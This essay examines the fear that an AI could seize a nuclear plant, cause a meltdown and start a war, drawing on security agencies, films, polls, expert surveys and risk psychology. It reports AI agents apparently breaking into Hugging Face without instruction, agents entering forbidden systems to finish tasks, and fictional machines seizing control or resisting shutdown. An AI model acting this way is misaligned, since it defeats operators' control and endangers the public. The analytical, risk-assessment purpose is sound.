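# The fear that an AI could take over a nuclear power plant, cause a meltdown and start a war

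## The story and the steps it depends on

A common fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine will take control of a nuclear power plant, cause a meltdown and so start a war. In the usual version, a company or a government puts an AI in charge of a reactor, or the AI breaks into the plant's computers. The reactor then melts down, meaning that its fuel melts because nothing carries its heat away. Radioactive material drifts over a city or a border, one country blames another, and the two go to war. People tell much the same story about an AI that freezes a bank's payment system, blacks out an electricity grid or poisons a water supply.

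Some well-known warnings sound like this story but cover only part of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told The Guardian in November 2026 that AI could soon cause a crisis like Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor disaster in Soviet Ukraine. According to *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, an article from the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, he was referring to the scale of the crisis, not to a nuclear accident. His examples were an AI-enabled attack on the power supply and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week.

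### Six steps

For the full story to come true, six things have to happen:

1. An AI gains access to a plant.
2. It can command equipment that matters.
3. It has a reason, an instruction or a fault that leads to harm.
4. The plant's safety systems fail to stop the damage.
5. Radioactivity escapes.
6. Governments respond with war.

The steps are numbered in logical order, which isn't always the order in which they would happen. When people order an attack, for example, the instruction comes before the access. The chain can also stop at any point. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a range of outcomes from cyber operations against nuclear sites: stolen information, lost monitoring software, operating difficulties, a reactor shutdown and, at the extreme, a meltdown.

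Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts should write out a feared AI catastrophe in causal detail before anyone estimates its probability. They borrow the idea from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 in the morning, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in the car and a light wind from the south-west. With that much detail, an underwriter can start counting the buildings and workers the bomb would affect, even though no such bomb has ever gone off. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to bring up dangers that past experience would never suggest and to limit the weight people give to implausible ones.

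The steps also settle how the arithmetic works. The chance of the whole story is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second once the first has happened, and so on down the list:

P(story) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

If each of the six steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have a chance of 1 in 64; with nine chances in ten at each step, it would have a chance slightly above one half. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a long chain of steps does not by itself make a story unlikely. An intruder skilled enough to get through one barrier is also more likely than the average intruder to get through the next, so estimating the six chances separately and multiplying them tends to understate the chance of the whole story. There is also more than one route through the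 first three steps, and the chances of the separate routes add up.

### Agents, offices and machinery

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal, with little or no human input between steps. A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one is not an agent in this sense. If the same model is given a goal, a web browser and permission to run programs, it can try an action, read the result and choose its next action.

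Much of the AI used in industry is simpler than that. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies describe typical uses in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). One is a model that uses past sensor readings to estimate when a generator will need repair. A maintenance crew then decides what to do with the estimate.

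Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers (the heavy switches that cut an electrical circuit). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts transport systems and building controls as operational technology, and says every kind of critical infrastructure uses it. For example, a pipe may have to stay at a certain pressure. A sensor measures the pressure, and a small dedicated computer called a controller compares the reading with the value engineers have set, then opens or closes a valve to correct any difference. The cycle then repeats.

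Office computers handle email, payroll, purchasing and documents. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) contrasts office systems, which manage data, with operational technology, which controls the physical world. People therefore maintain the two differently. Office staff can restart a faulty machine and tolerate a short interruption, but plant engineers may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead and must test each software update before installing it. They also keep their equipment for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines. As a result, known weaknesses can go unfixed for longer in the computers that run machinery.

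Engineers often describe a site as a stack of levels, using the Purdue Model. Level 0 is the sensors and motors that measure and drive the physical process. Level 1 is the controllers, level 2 is the screens operators use to supervise the process, and level 3 is site-wide systems, such as stores of past operating data. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network. According to CISA and its partners, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many agents, typically work on the business levels, while simpler predictive models work further down. An intruder who reads a manager's email has reached the top of the stack. To move a pump, the intruder also needs a path down through the levels and a controller that accepts the command.

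Isolation means keeping plant systems unreachable from outside networks, either by physical separation or by devices that only pass data outward. NIST warns that industrial systems are less isolated than they used to be. They once ran on specialised equipment with no outside connection, but owners have since linked many of them to corporate networks and opened them to remote access. Isolation can still stop an intruder from controlling a plant. In 2019 intruders got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant, but isolation kept them out of the operational control systems, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reports in *Growing AI Adoption Risks Nuke Plant Cyberattacks*.

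### Three versions of the story

The phrase "an AI takes over a plant" can describe three different events, and people who tell the story often shift between them.

In the first, operators give an AI control themselves, and a fault causes the harm, without an attacker or any hostile aim. The HSToday column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that balances the load on a power grid. During a heat wave unlike anything in its training data, the system calculates that cutting off a region is the best available choice, and the cut sets off further failures. The likelihood of such an event depends on which tasks operators and regulators allow AI to perform, and on how those systems behave in conditions their designers did not foresee. Operators control most of the safeguards. CISA and its partners recommend human approval for important actions, thresholds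 at which a person steps in, and conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. They also advise against leaving safety decisions to language models.

In a human-directed attack, people choose and steer the attack and use AI as one of their tools. In January 2026, attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to identify monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility but failed to breach its operational controls, according to *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The useful evidence about this kind of attack is which states and criminals want to carry one out, what they have managed so far, and how much AI adds to their skill. The safeguards include barriers in the target's network, AI companies' controls on misuse, and governments' ability to prosecute attackers or threaten to retaliate.

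A highly automated attack still belongs here if people decided to launch it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a large cyberattack that ran without substantial human intervention. Fortune reported that Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an attempt to get into around 30 organisations.

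In a self-initiated intrusion, an AI agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter. Hinton's example is from the summer of 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked together to get into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He saw the episode as a kind of warning and compared it to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, in *Yapay zekanın babası Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı uyardı*. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, IST's Mariami Tkeshelashvili also says recent cybersecurity incidents involved "loss of control of frontier models".

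The evidence that matters for judging this version is how agents behave, in tests and in ordinary use, when a barrier blocks their goal, and how quickly their developers notice. The records of hostile states and criminals are little help. Developers can run agents in sealed test environments, give them narrow permissions and keep the means to stop them. The threat of prison or retaliation doesn't deter software, though it may somewhat deter the company that runs it. But a barrier inside the plant's network can work against either kind of intruder.

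Hinton distinguishes the risk of people misusing AI, which he thinks is already present, from the risk of AI becoming a bad actor in its own right, and he calls the two very different. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about simulated industrial systems and had them draw up attack plans. The Yeni Şafak headline about models that "plot infrastructure attacks" refers to this study, but it could be read as a report of machines acting on their own. Frenos stressed that its study did not show that AI could pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The study is therefore evidence about what people might do with AI's help, not about what an AI agent might do uninstructed.

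Even if an AI broke into a computer on its own initiative, that would not show that it meant to hurt anyone. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, where "aims" describes a pattern in what the system does and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. An agent might enter a forbidden computer because a file there would help it finish an ordinary task. Nobody intended the method, but the final goal is still the one the user set. Such an agent would go on to damage a reactor only if it also had a different aim, malfunctioned, or had a task it could complete by causing the damage.

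The HSToday columnist also describes a mixed case, in which an adversary feeds false readings to the sensors of a grid-management AI that the operators trust, and the AI triggers the blackout. Anyone assessing that case needs evidence about both the attacker and the AI, and safeguards against both.

### Banks, grids and water

The stories about other targets share the first three steps with the nuclear story but differ after that. An AI has to get in, it has to reach something that matters, and a reason, an instruction or a fault has to lead it to cause harm. As at a nuclear plant, operators, attackers or the AI itself can start the sequence.

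At a bank, a takeover would mostly affect data, such as account balances and payment orders, and might not involve any valves or breakers. People and firms could be unable to pay one another or trust their records, and much would depend on whether the bank had sound copies to restore. On a power grid, the equipment is physical and the immediate harm is a blackout, which disrupts whatever runs on electricity. Chatham House lists transport, government and healthcare among the services that an unreliable grid would disrupt, and warns of excess deaths if healthcare suffers. At a waterworks, pumps and chemical dosing matter most, and the result could be dry taps or unsafe water.

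None of these stories requires a reactor's safety systems to fail or radioactivity to escape. They depend instead on how long the outage lasts and how good the backups are. Hinton thinks society could recover from the sort of outage he has in mind, and that the shock would make people pay attention.

The grid and nuclear scenarios can also overlap. Chatham House points out that a cyber operation that takes a nuclear plant offline removes a steady source of electricity from the grid. A nuclear site that loses outside power can also have difficulty cooling the nuclear material it stores.

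### The question at each step

The first step, access, depends on how an AI would get inside a plant, whether through an owner's decision, an attacker's effort or an agent's own actions, and how far past the office network it would get. The second, command, depends on whether it could reach equipment that can endanger the reactor from there, and whether that equipment would carry out its commands. The third, cause, depends on who or what would supply the aim, the instruction or the fault, and whether the result would be serious damage or only a nuisance.

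The fourth question is about reactor engineering. Could someone who controls the equipment used in normal operation also defeat the separate systems that shut the reactor down and cool its fuel? If the fuel did melt, would the plant's remaining barriers contain the radioactivity? The last step depends partly on attribution, which means working out who or what caused an attack or failure and saying so publicly. If radioactivity escaped, could governments tell whether the cause was an operator's mistake, a rival's attack or a company's runaway AI agent, and would any of the three lead them to war?

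## How films, headlines and officials tell the story, and who believes it

In the best-known films about a machine that starts a nuclear war, the machine uses missiles rather than a reactor meltdown. It usually has the missiles because a government put it in control of them.

### Machines with missiles

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, a British former naval officer. In the film, the US government builds a supercomputer inside a mountain, gives it sole control of the country's nuclear arsenal and seals it in so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus then discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each machine fires a missile, and the governments give in. Colossus's purpose is still to prevent war, as its builders intended, but it decides that the surest way to do so is to rule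 humanity by threat.

In *WarGames* (1983), the US military puts a computer in charge of launching missiles after some of the human crews refuse to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager gets into the system, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. Officers mistake the simulated Soviet missiles on their screens for real ones, while the computer, still trying to win, searches for the launch codes. The danger comes from these human mistakes and a program that pursues its goal too literally, without anyone wanting a war or the computer seeking power.

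The most famous of these machines is Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984). Its owners trust it to run everything, but it comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. In the 1991 sequel, we learn that it did this by firing missiles at Russia when its operators tried to switch it off, because it expected the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in America. This is an early version of the last step in the nuclear-plant story, in which one country retaliates against another for something a machine did.

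Only the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), have an AI that hacks into nuclear weapons. The AI, called the Entity, begins as a cyberweapon and escapes its makers' control. It falsifies what people see on their screens, then takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one, intending to wipe out humanity. The US president has to consider striking the other countries first.

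In the three older stories, the owners supply both the access and the command, the first two of the six steps. The fourth and fifth steps disappear because a nuclear missile is built to destroy a city when a valid order arrives, so a machine that can give the order has no reactor safety systems to defeat and no containment to breach. Viewers can learn from these films why it is foolish to let a machine decide whether to launch, but they will learn almost nothing about whether an AI could damage a power plant.

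In *Blackhat* (2015), a human criminal sabotages the cooling pumps of a nuclear plant in Hong Kong to rehearse a scheme to profit from the price of tin, and no war follows. The fear that an AI could cause a meltdown and start a war seems to combine the reactor attack in films like this with the plots of films about rogue machines and war.

### One word for reactors and missiles

Public speech makes it easy to combine fears about nuclear plants and nuclear weapons, because "nuclear" covers both. In 2016 President Barack Obama discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, as MIT News reported. In the interview, which WIRED published that October, Obama gave two examples of a specialised AI that could do great harm. One was an algorithm for maximising profits on the New York Stock Exchange, which could bring down the market or at least make people doubt its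 integrity. The other was an algorithm whose only job was to get into the nuclear codes and launch missiles.

Obama was talking about weapons, and in both of his examples a person sets the goal. He said he would tell his national security team not to worry as much yet "about machines taking over the world" and to worry more about hostile states and groups that could penetrate computer systems. He considered this much the same work as existing cybersecurity, but against better opponents. Of the three versions of the story, he was warning about attacks directed by humans and playing down those an AI starts on its own.

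The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, then used the interview to raise a different danger. In *Cyberattacks on Nuclear Power Plants*, NTI quoted the passage about launch codes, agreed with the president, and then discussed weaknesses in "nuclear-related systems more broadly", including those at civilian facilities. NTI thought a cyberattack on such a facility could cause a release of radiation as serious as one from an accident or a physical attack. It had looked at 47 countries that held weapons-usable material or had important facilities open to sabotage, and 20 of them had no regulations on cybersecurity at nuclear sites.

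NTI, a nuclear security group, was reasonable to raise this, and it ran separate projects on facilities and on the command of nuclear weapons. But its figure of 20 countries was based on laws and regulations, which falls far short of showing that anyone could cause a meltdown. A reader who moves quickly from Obama's remark to that figure could easily think he had warned about AI and power plants.

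Officials also tell this story about other infrastructure, and did so before AI became the usual villain. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers would derail trains, contaminate city water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. People now tell the same story about grids and water, with an AI in place of Panetta's human attackers.

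### From a survey answer to a robot war

A comparison with nuclear war can be retold as a prediction of one. The clearest example began with *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces chatbots and translation software. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" could happen this century because of decisions that AI or machine-learning systems make.

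This item uses nuclear war as a measure of how bad a catastrophe would be. A respondent who feared an engineered pandemic or a slow loss of human control over the economy could agree with it. Michael and colleagues did not ask how the catastrophe would come about, so their figure can't show how many researchers worry about missiles, let alone reactors.

Reports of the survey give two sample sizes, and both are correct. 480 people completed it, but only 327 were in the group Michael and colleagues wanted to study, researchers with at least two recent publications at the field's main venues. The published results are based on those 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. The 36% also leaves out anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say. Since fewer than a fifth gave such answers to any given question, the 36% represents between 94 and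 118 people, not the 173 you would get by applying it to all 480.

The 36% combines "agree" with "weakly agree". The form had no neutral option, and respondents were asked to pick a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. But some respondents complained that all-out nuclear war was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues therefore think the figure understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions" at all, since people choose the data, the design and the uses.

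The wording first changed in the paper itself, which labels the item "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents never saw this label, which leaves out "plausible", "this century" and the comparison with a war. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual review of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, printed the label on a chart and reported that 480 people completed the survey.

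Newspapers and websites took the finding from Stanford. The Fortune article *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023) kept the word "could" but presented the 36% as researchers who did not see AI's transformation of society as positive. That can't be true of most of them. In the same survey, according to Stanford HAI, 87% expected the future effect of NLP research to be good on balance. Even if the other 13% were all among the 36%, nearly two-thirds of the 36% would still expect more good than harm.

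IT-Online, a South African technology site, went further and reported that over a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. Its source was a company that sells private internet connections. The Jerusalem Post admitted that the survey had not exactly explained how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe. It then discussed nuclear fission, a chatbot that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, and a researcher who had coaxed ChatGPT into giving advice on a dirty bomb. One tabloid wrote of robots unleashing a "Terminator-style" war.

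These writers did not invent any numbers, but their small changes of wording turned a judgement about how bad things could get into a forecast of a nuclear event. Each change made the sentence shorter or livelier. Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl was also about scale, and it is easy to misread in the same way.

### What pollsters have asked the public

Three American polls from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how worried the public is. Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation concerned with technology and national security. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, describes the results, and Semafor covered them on 7 October 2025 in *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*. The other two are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Fox News survey, which two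 polling firms carried out in the same week of March 2026.

| Poll | Respondents | Date | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | Reported October 2025 | How likely are foreign governments to use AI to attack the US within two decades? | 43% very likely, 44% somewhat likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 US adults | 19–23 March 2026 | How concerned are you about AI? | 38% very concerned, 42% somewhat concerned |
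| Fox News | 1,001 US registered voters | 20–23 March 2026 | How concerned are you about AI, among other national issues? | 66% extremely or very concerned |

None of the three polls reports a question about AI and nuclear plants, so we can't tell from them how many people believe the story, and the 87% doesn't measure it. The Gallup question names foreign governments as the attackers, so it concerns attacks directed by humans. It also doesn't define "attack", so people could answer "very likely" whether they expect a flood of fake videos before an election or a blackout.

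The other two questions are even broader, since a person can be concerned about AI because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Quinnipiac's 80% includes people who are only somewhat concerned and Fox's 66% doesn't, so the gap between them doesn't mean the results conflict.

The US was in its fifth week of conflict with Iran when Fox ran the poll, and as many people were worried about AI as about an Iranian nuclear bomb. Far more were worried about inflation (86%) and healthcare (81%). But concern about AI had risen ten points since Fox first asked in 2023.

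In a Quinnipiac University poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Democrats were more likely to be very concerned than Republicans (49% to 28%), and women more likely than men (44% to 32%). Concern varied little by age, though it was somewhat lower in the oldest group.

The poll questions come close to the plot of the older films, in which a government hands a machine the decision to kill. In the Fox News survey, 93% of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on any military strike that could kill people. Quinnipiac found 51% against letting the military use AI even to select targets, with 36% in favour. The fictional builders of Colossus and Skynet also had a rival to consider, and support for AI weapons rises when people are asked about rivals. Vigers and Lall report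 that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53% did if other countries developed them first.

### What a panel of experts expects

Specialists' estimates are just as easy to misread. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those in their own field.

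On average, the experts estimated a 21% chance (95% confidence interval about 15% to 27.5%) that AI would cause catastrophic harm through weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 12%. Only about 27% of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, but that was more than for any other risk.

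An AI-caused meltdown would be one small part of the 21% chance of catastrophe within five years that the experts gave, and they did not estimate how small. The category also includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear arms. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or grave damage to something intangible such as democracy. A cyberattack that paralysed payments for weeks and killed nobody might qualify.

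Saeri and colleagues' own comparison with earlier forecasting tournaments shows how much the definition of a catastrophe matters. In those tournaments, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and forecasters put the chance of one by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also describe their averages as a summary of what experts believe, and they don't claim that the figures match real-world frequencies.

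The panel and the public do seem to agree that people using AI as a weapon are a leading danger. The experts also saw some risk from machines acting on their own. They gave almost the same chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to a separate category, dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from misaligned AI and accidents as well as misuse. They rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. One panellist singled out national security, where AI failures "could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences", which is closer to the story's final step, a war, than anything in the polls.

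### Do the stories mislead?

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, made the best-known case against such stories in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013). He was writing about hypothetical disasters caused by hackers, like the one Panetta described. Lawson argued that these scenarios repeat an old Western fear of technology out of control, tend to be unrealistic, and push governments towards harmful policies. They tend to assume that a society collapses when its technology fails, but he cited the history of wartime bombing and disaster research to show that people who lose vital services have mostly stayed calm, helped one another and improvised. He thought governments would do better to invest in resilience, so that communities can cope with a failure whatever its cause.

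Much of this still holds for the stories about banks, grids and water. An AI may make it easier to break into a utility, but it doesn't make customers more likely to panic during a blackout. Lawson's evidence is weaker for a reactor accident, because a release of radioactivity can keep people out of their homes for years, while a blackout ends when engineers restore the power. His argument is also mainly about what follows an attack, so it doesn't establish whether a human or an AI could get into the plant.

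A newer objection is that dramatic stories about AI distract from harm it is already doing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) attributes this view to people who favour "responsible development" of AI and see talk of human extinction as a diversion from lost jobs and misinformation. If this view is correct, a public that pictures reactor meltdowns will pay less attention to duller problems.

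In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

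This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and a frightening headline uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a newspaper has limited pages. Either could neglect present harms even if every reader cared about both those harms and existential risk. The headlines also concerned existential risk in general, so the effect of a more specific image, such as a reactor on fire, is still unknown.

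These stories may mislead people mainly about where the danger begins. In most of the films, the decisive mistake happens long before the machine misbehaves, when somebody connects it to the missiles and removes the people who could say no, but audiences remember the machine. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, found a similar gap in awareness outside fiction. They gave 960 Americans scenarios about a made-up chatbot that went wrong in various ways. Participants knew about failures they could see in its output, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of failures that began with the developers, such as problems in how they collected and used data. A chatbot is very different from a control room, but someone who thinks of AI danger as a machine turning bad may not ask who gave it access, what it was allowed to do or who was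 supposed to be watching.

Vivid warnings can also be useful, and *WarGames* is the best example. Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his senior military adviser, General John Vessey, whether anything like it could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in *Dark Territory* (2016), Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan's question led to a 1984 directive on the security of government computers. The film got most of its technical details wrong, but it prompted him to ask a question that specialists had failed to raise with him. Lawson's worry about policy also applies here, because the directive gave the National Security Agency, a military intelligence service, wide powers over civilian computers. Congress took back much of that power in 1987.

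The other argument for warnings is that the stakes are high. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper addressed to language-technology researchers, argues that even a small risk of a global catastrophe "warrants a dramatic response", so far as the concern behind it is valid. It also acknowledges that false alarms could do harm, since public or regulatory pressure could block useful technology. This reasoning can justify investigating an unlikely disaster, but it can't show that any particular disaster is possible. A war between nuclear powers would be a global catastrophe, but a single meltdown might not be, so the stakes in this story depend largely on whether a meltdown could start a war.

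A warning probably helps people think more clearly if it explains how the disaster would happen. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about causes and predictions, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of that debate, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but differ on how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but evidence can narrow disagreements of this kind. The warning that "AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe" contains no causal step that a reactor engineer or a security specialist could check. The detailed scenarios that Carpenter and colleagues recommend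 are just as frightening, but a specialist can identify the step that fails.

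## Why the story convinces

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge dangers they have never experienced. Their findings help explain why someone might think an AI is likely to cause a meltdown and start a war, even with no evidence for any of the steps. The findings don't show that the story is false.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by the risk of death they posed to society. Slovic later discussed the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both put nuclear power first, ahead of cars, handguns and smoking. Members of a business and professional club put it eighth. Fifteen specialists in risk assessment put cars first and nuclear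 power twentieth, just behind railways.

The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year. The League members and the students were thinking of an exceptionally bad year when they ranked nuclear power. They estimated that it would kill the fewest people of all 30 hazards in an ordinary year, but when the psychologists asked how many would die if the next year went exceptionally badly, many expected a nuclear disaster with more than 10,000 deaths.

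In later work, people rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities, such as whether people choose to be exposed and whether scientists understand the risk. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic could reduce most of them to two dimensions, "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread risk if people feel unable to control it, it could kill many at once, and those who bear the danger aren't those who get the benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Reactor accidents scored high on both. Dread mattered more to lay people's judgements. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

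Slovic's lists didn't include an AI takeover, but it has most of the same qualities. It is new, few people understand how the software works, and by definition no person is in control. Having the AI take over a reactor adds a danger that people dreaded before chatbots existed. A frozen payment system requires fewer things to go wrong but frightens people less, which may be one reason the nuclear version is so memorable.

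Slovic thought lay people's judgments of risk partly reflected legitimate concerns that a count of annual deaths leaves out. One is whether a thousand people die in separate road accidents or in a single accident that also empties a region. Another is whether the risk is voluntary. These are good reasons to take more precautions against a meltdown than its average death toll would justify. But they concern how bad a meltdown would be, and someone can dread one intensely without knowing anything about how likely it is.

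### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. *Availability* (1973) describes an experiment in which people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. Of the 99 participants who were asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group.

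Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as a film, makes an example memorable. *The China Syndrome* opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In it, a television crew witnesses a near-disaster at a Californian nuclear plant, and a shift supervisor discovers that a contractor has faked safety records. One character explains that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

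Anyone who had seen *The China Syndrome* already had pictures to go with the news of the accident at Three Mile Island. It's harder to say how much fear the film added, because the accident would have frightened people anyway, and the League members and students had ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk before either event. The film's villains are a careless company and its contractor, but people who remember it have a vivid picture of a reactor in danger, which they can bring to a story about AI.

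Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even if it has never happened. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People who had imagined a Ford victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, and the same was true for Carter. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease. Those who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and muscle pain, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

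No AI has ever caused a meltdown, so people who try to remember an example will think of Chernobyl, Skynet or something they read recently. A machine taking over a control room is easier to picture than a badly configured router or an untested software update, so people may underestimate more mundane dangers like these.

### Why added detail persuades

The chance that two things both happen can never be greater than the chance of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasters respect this rule. They questioned 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other estimated the probability that, during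 the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations.

The invasion and the break in relations together are a special case of a break in relations, because relations could also break down over Berlin, a spy scandal or a shot-down aircraft. Yet the analysts' average estimate was 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The analysts also thought a 30% fall in American oil consumption was more likely when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in prices.

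No analyst contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. A break in relations with no stated cause probably seemed to the first group to come from nowhere. An invasion supplied a cause, and many of the analysts judged how coherent the story was rather than how likely it was. The wording of the question also matters. In another experiment in the same paper, far fewer people made the mistake when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted a description than when they asked for a percentage. That wording can't be used for AI-caused wars, because there is no set of cases to count.

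The nuclear story resembles the Polish question. A listener may find "An AI will break into a reactor, the core will melt, fallout will cross a border, and two nuclear powers will go to war" more convincing than "Two nuclear powers will go to war", because the longer version gives the war a cause and a sequence of events. It is still less probable than war from any cause. Carpenter and colleagues advise writing out feared catastrophes in detail, which lets a specialist check each step. But the detail can also make the whole sequence seem likelier than it is, so the specialist needs to estimate how likely each step is and not just react to the story.

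### Six steps at 30%

Suppose that each of the six steps in the nuclear story has a 30% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened. Most people would consider an event with a 30% chance quite possible. But the chance of the whole story is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.000729

or about 0.07%, which is roughly 1 in 1,400. The 30% is an invented figure, chosen only to show how quickly the total shrinks.

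People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain of events will happen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which participants chose between two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48%, compared with 50% for the first. They seemed to start from 90% and adjust too little for having to draw red seven times.

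But splitting an event into stages can also produce an estimate that is far too low. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, but Silver later acknowledged that it had been an educated guess, not the output of a statistical model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to forget how much they would have changed their minds once the early stages had happened, avoid giving any stage a very high probability, and leave out other ways to reach the same outcome.

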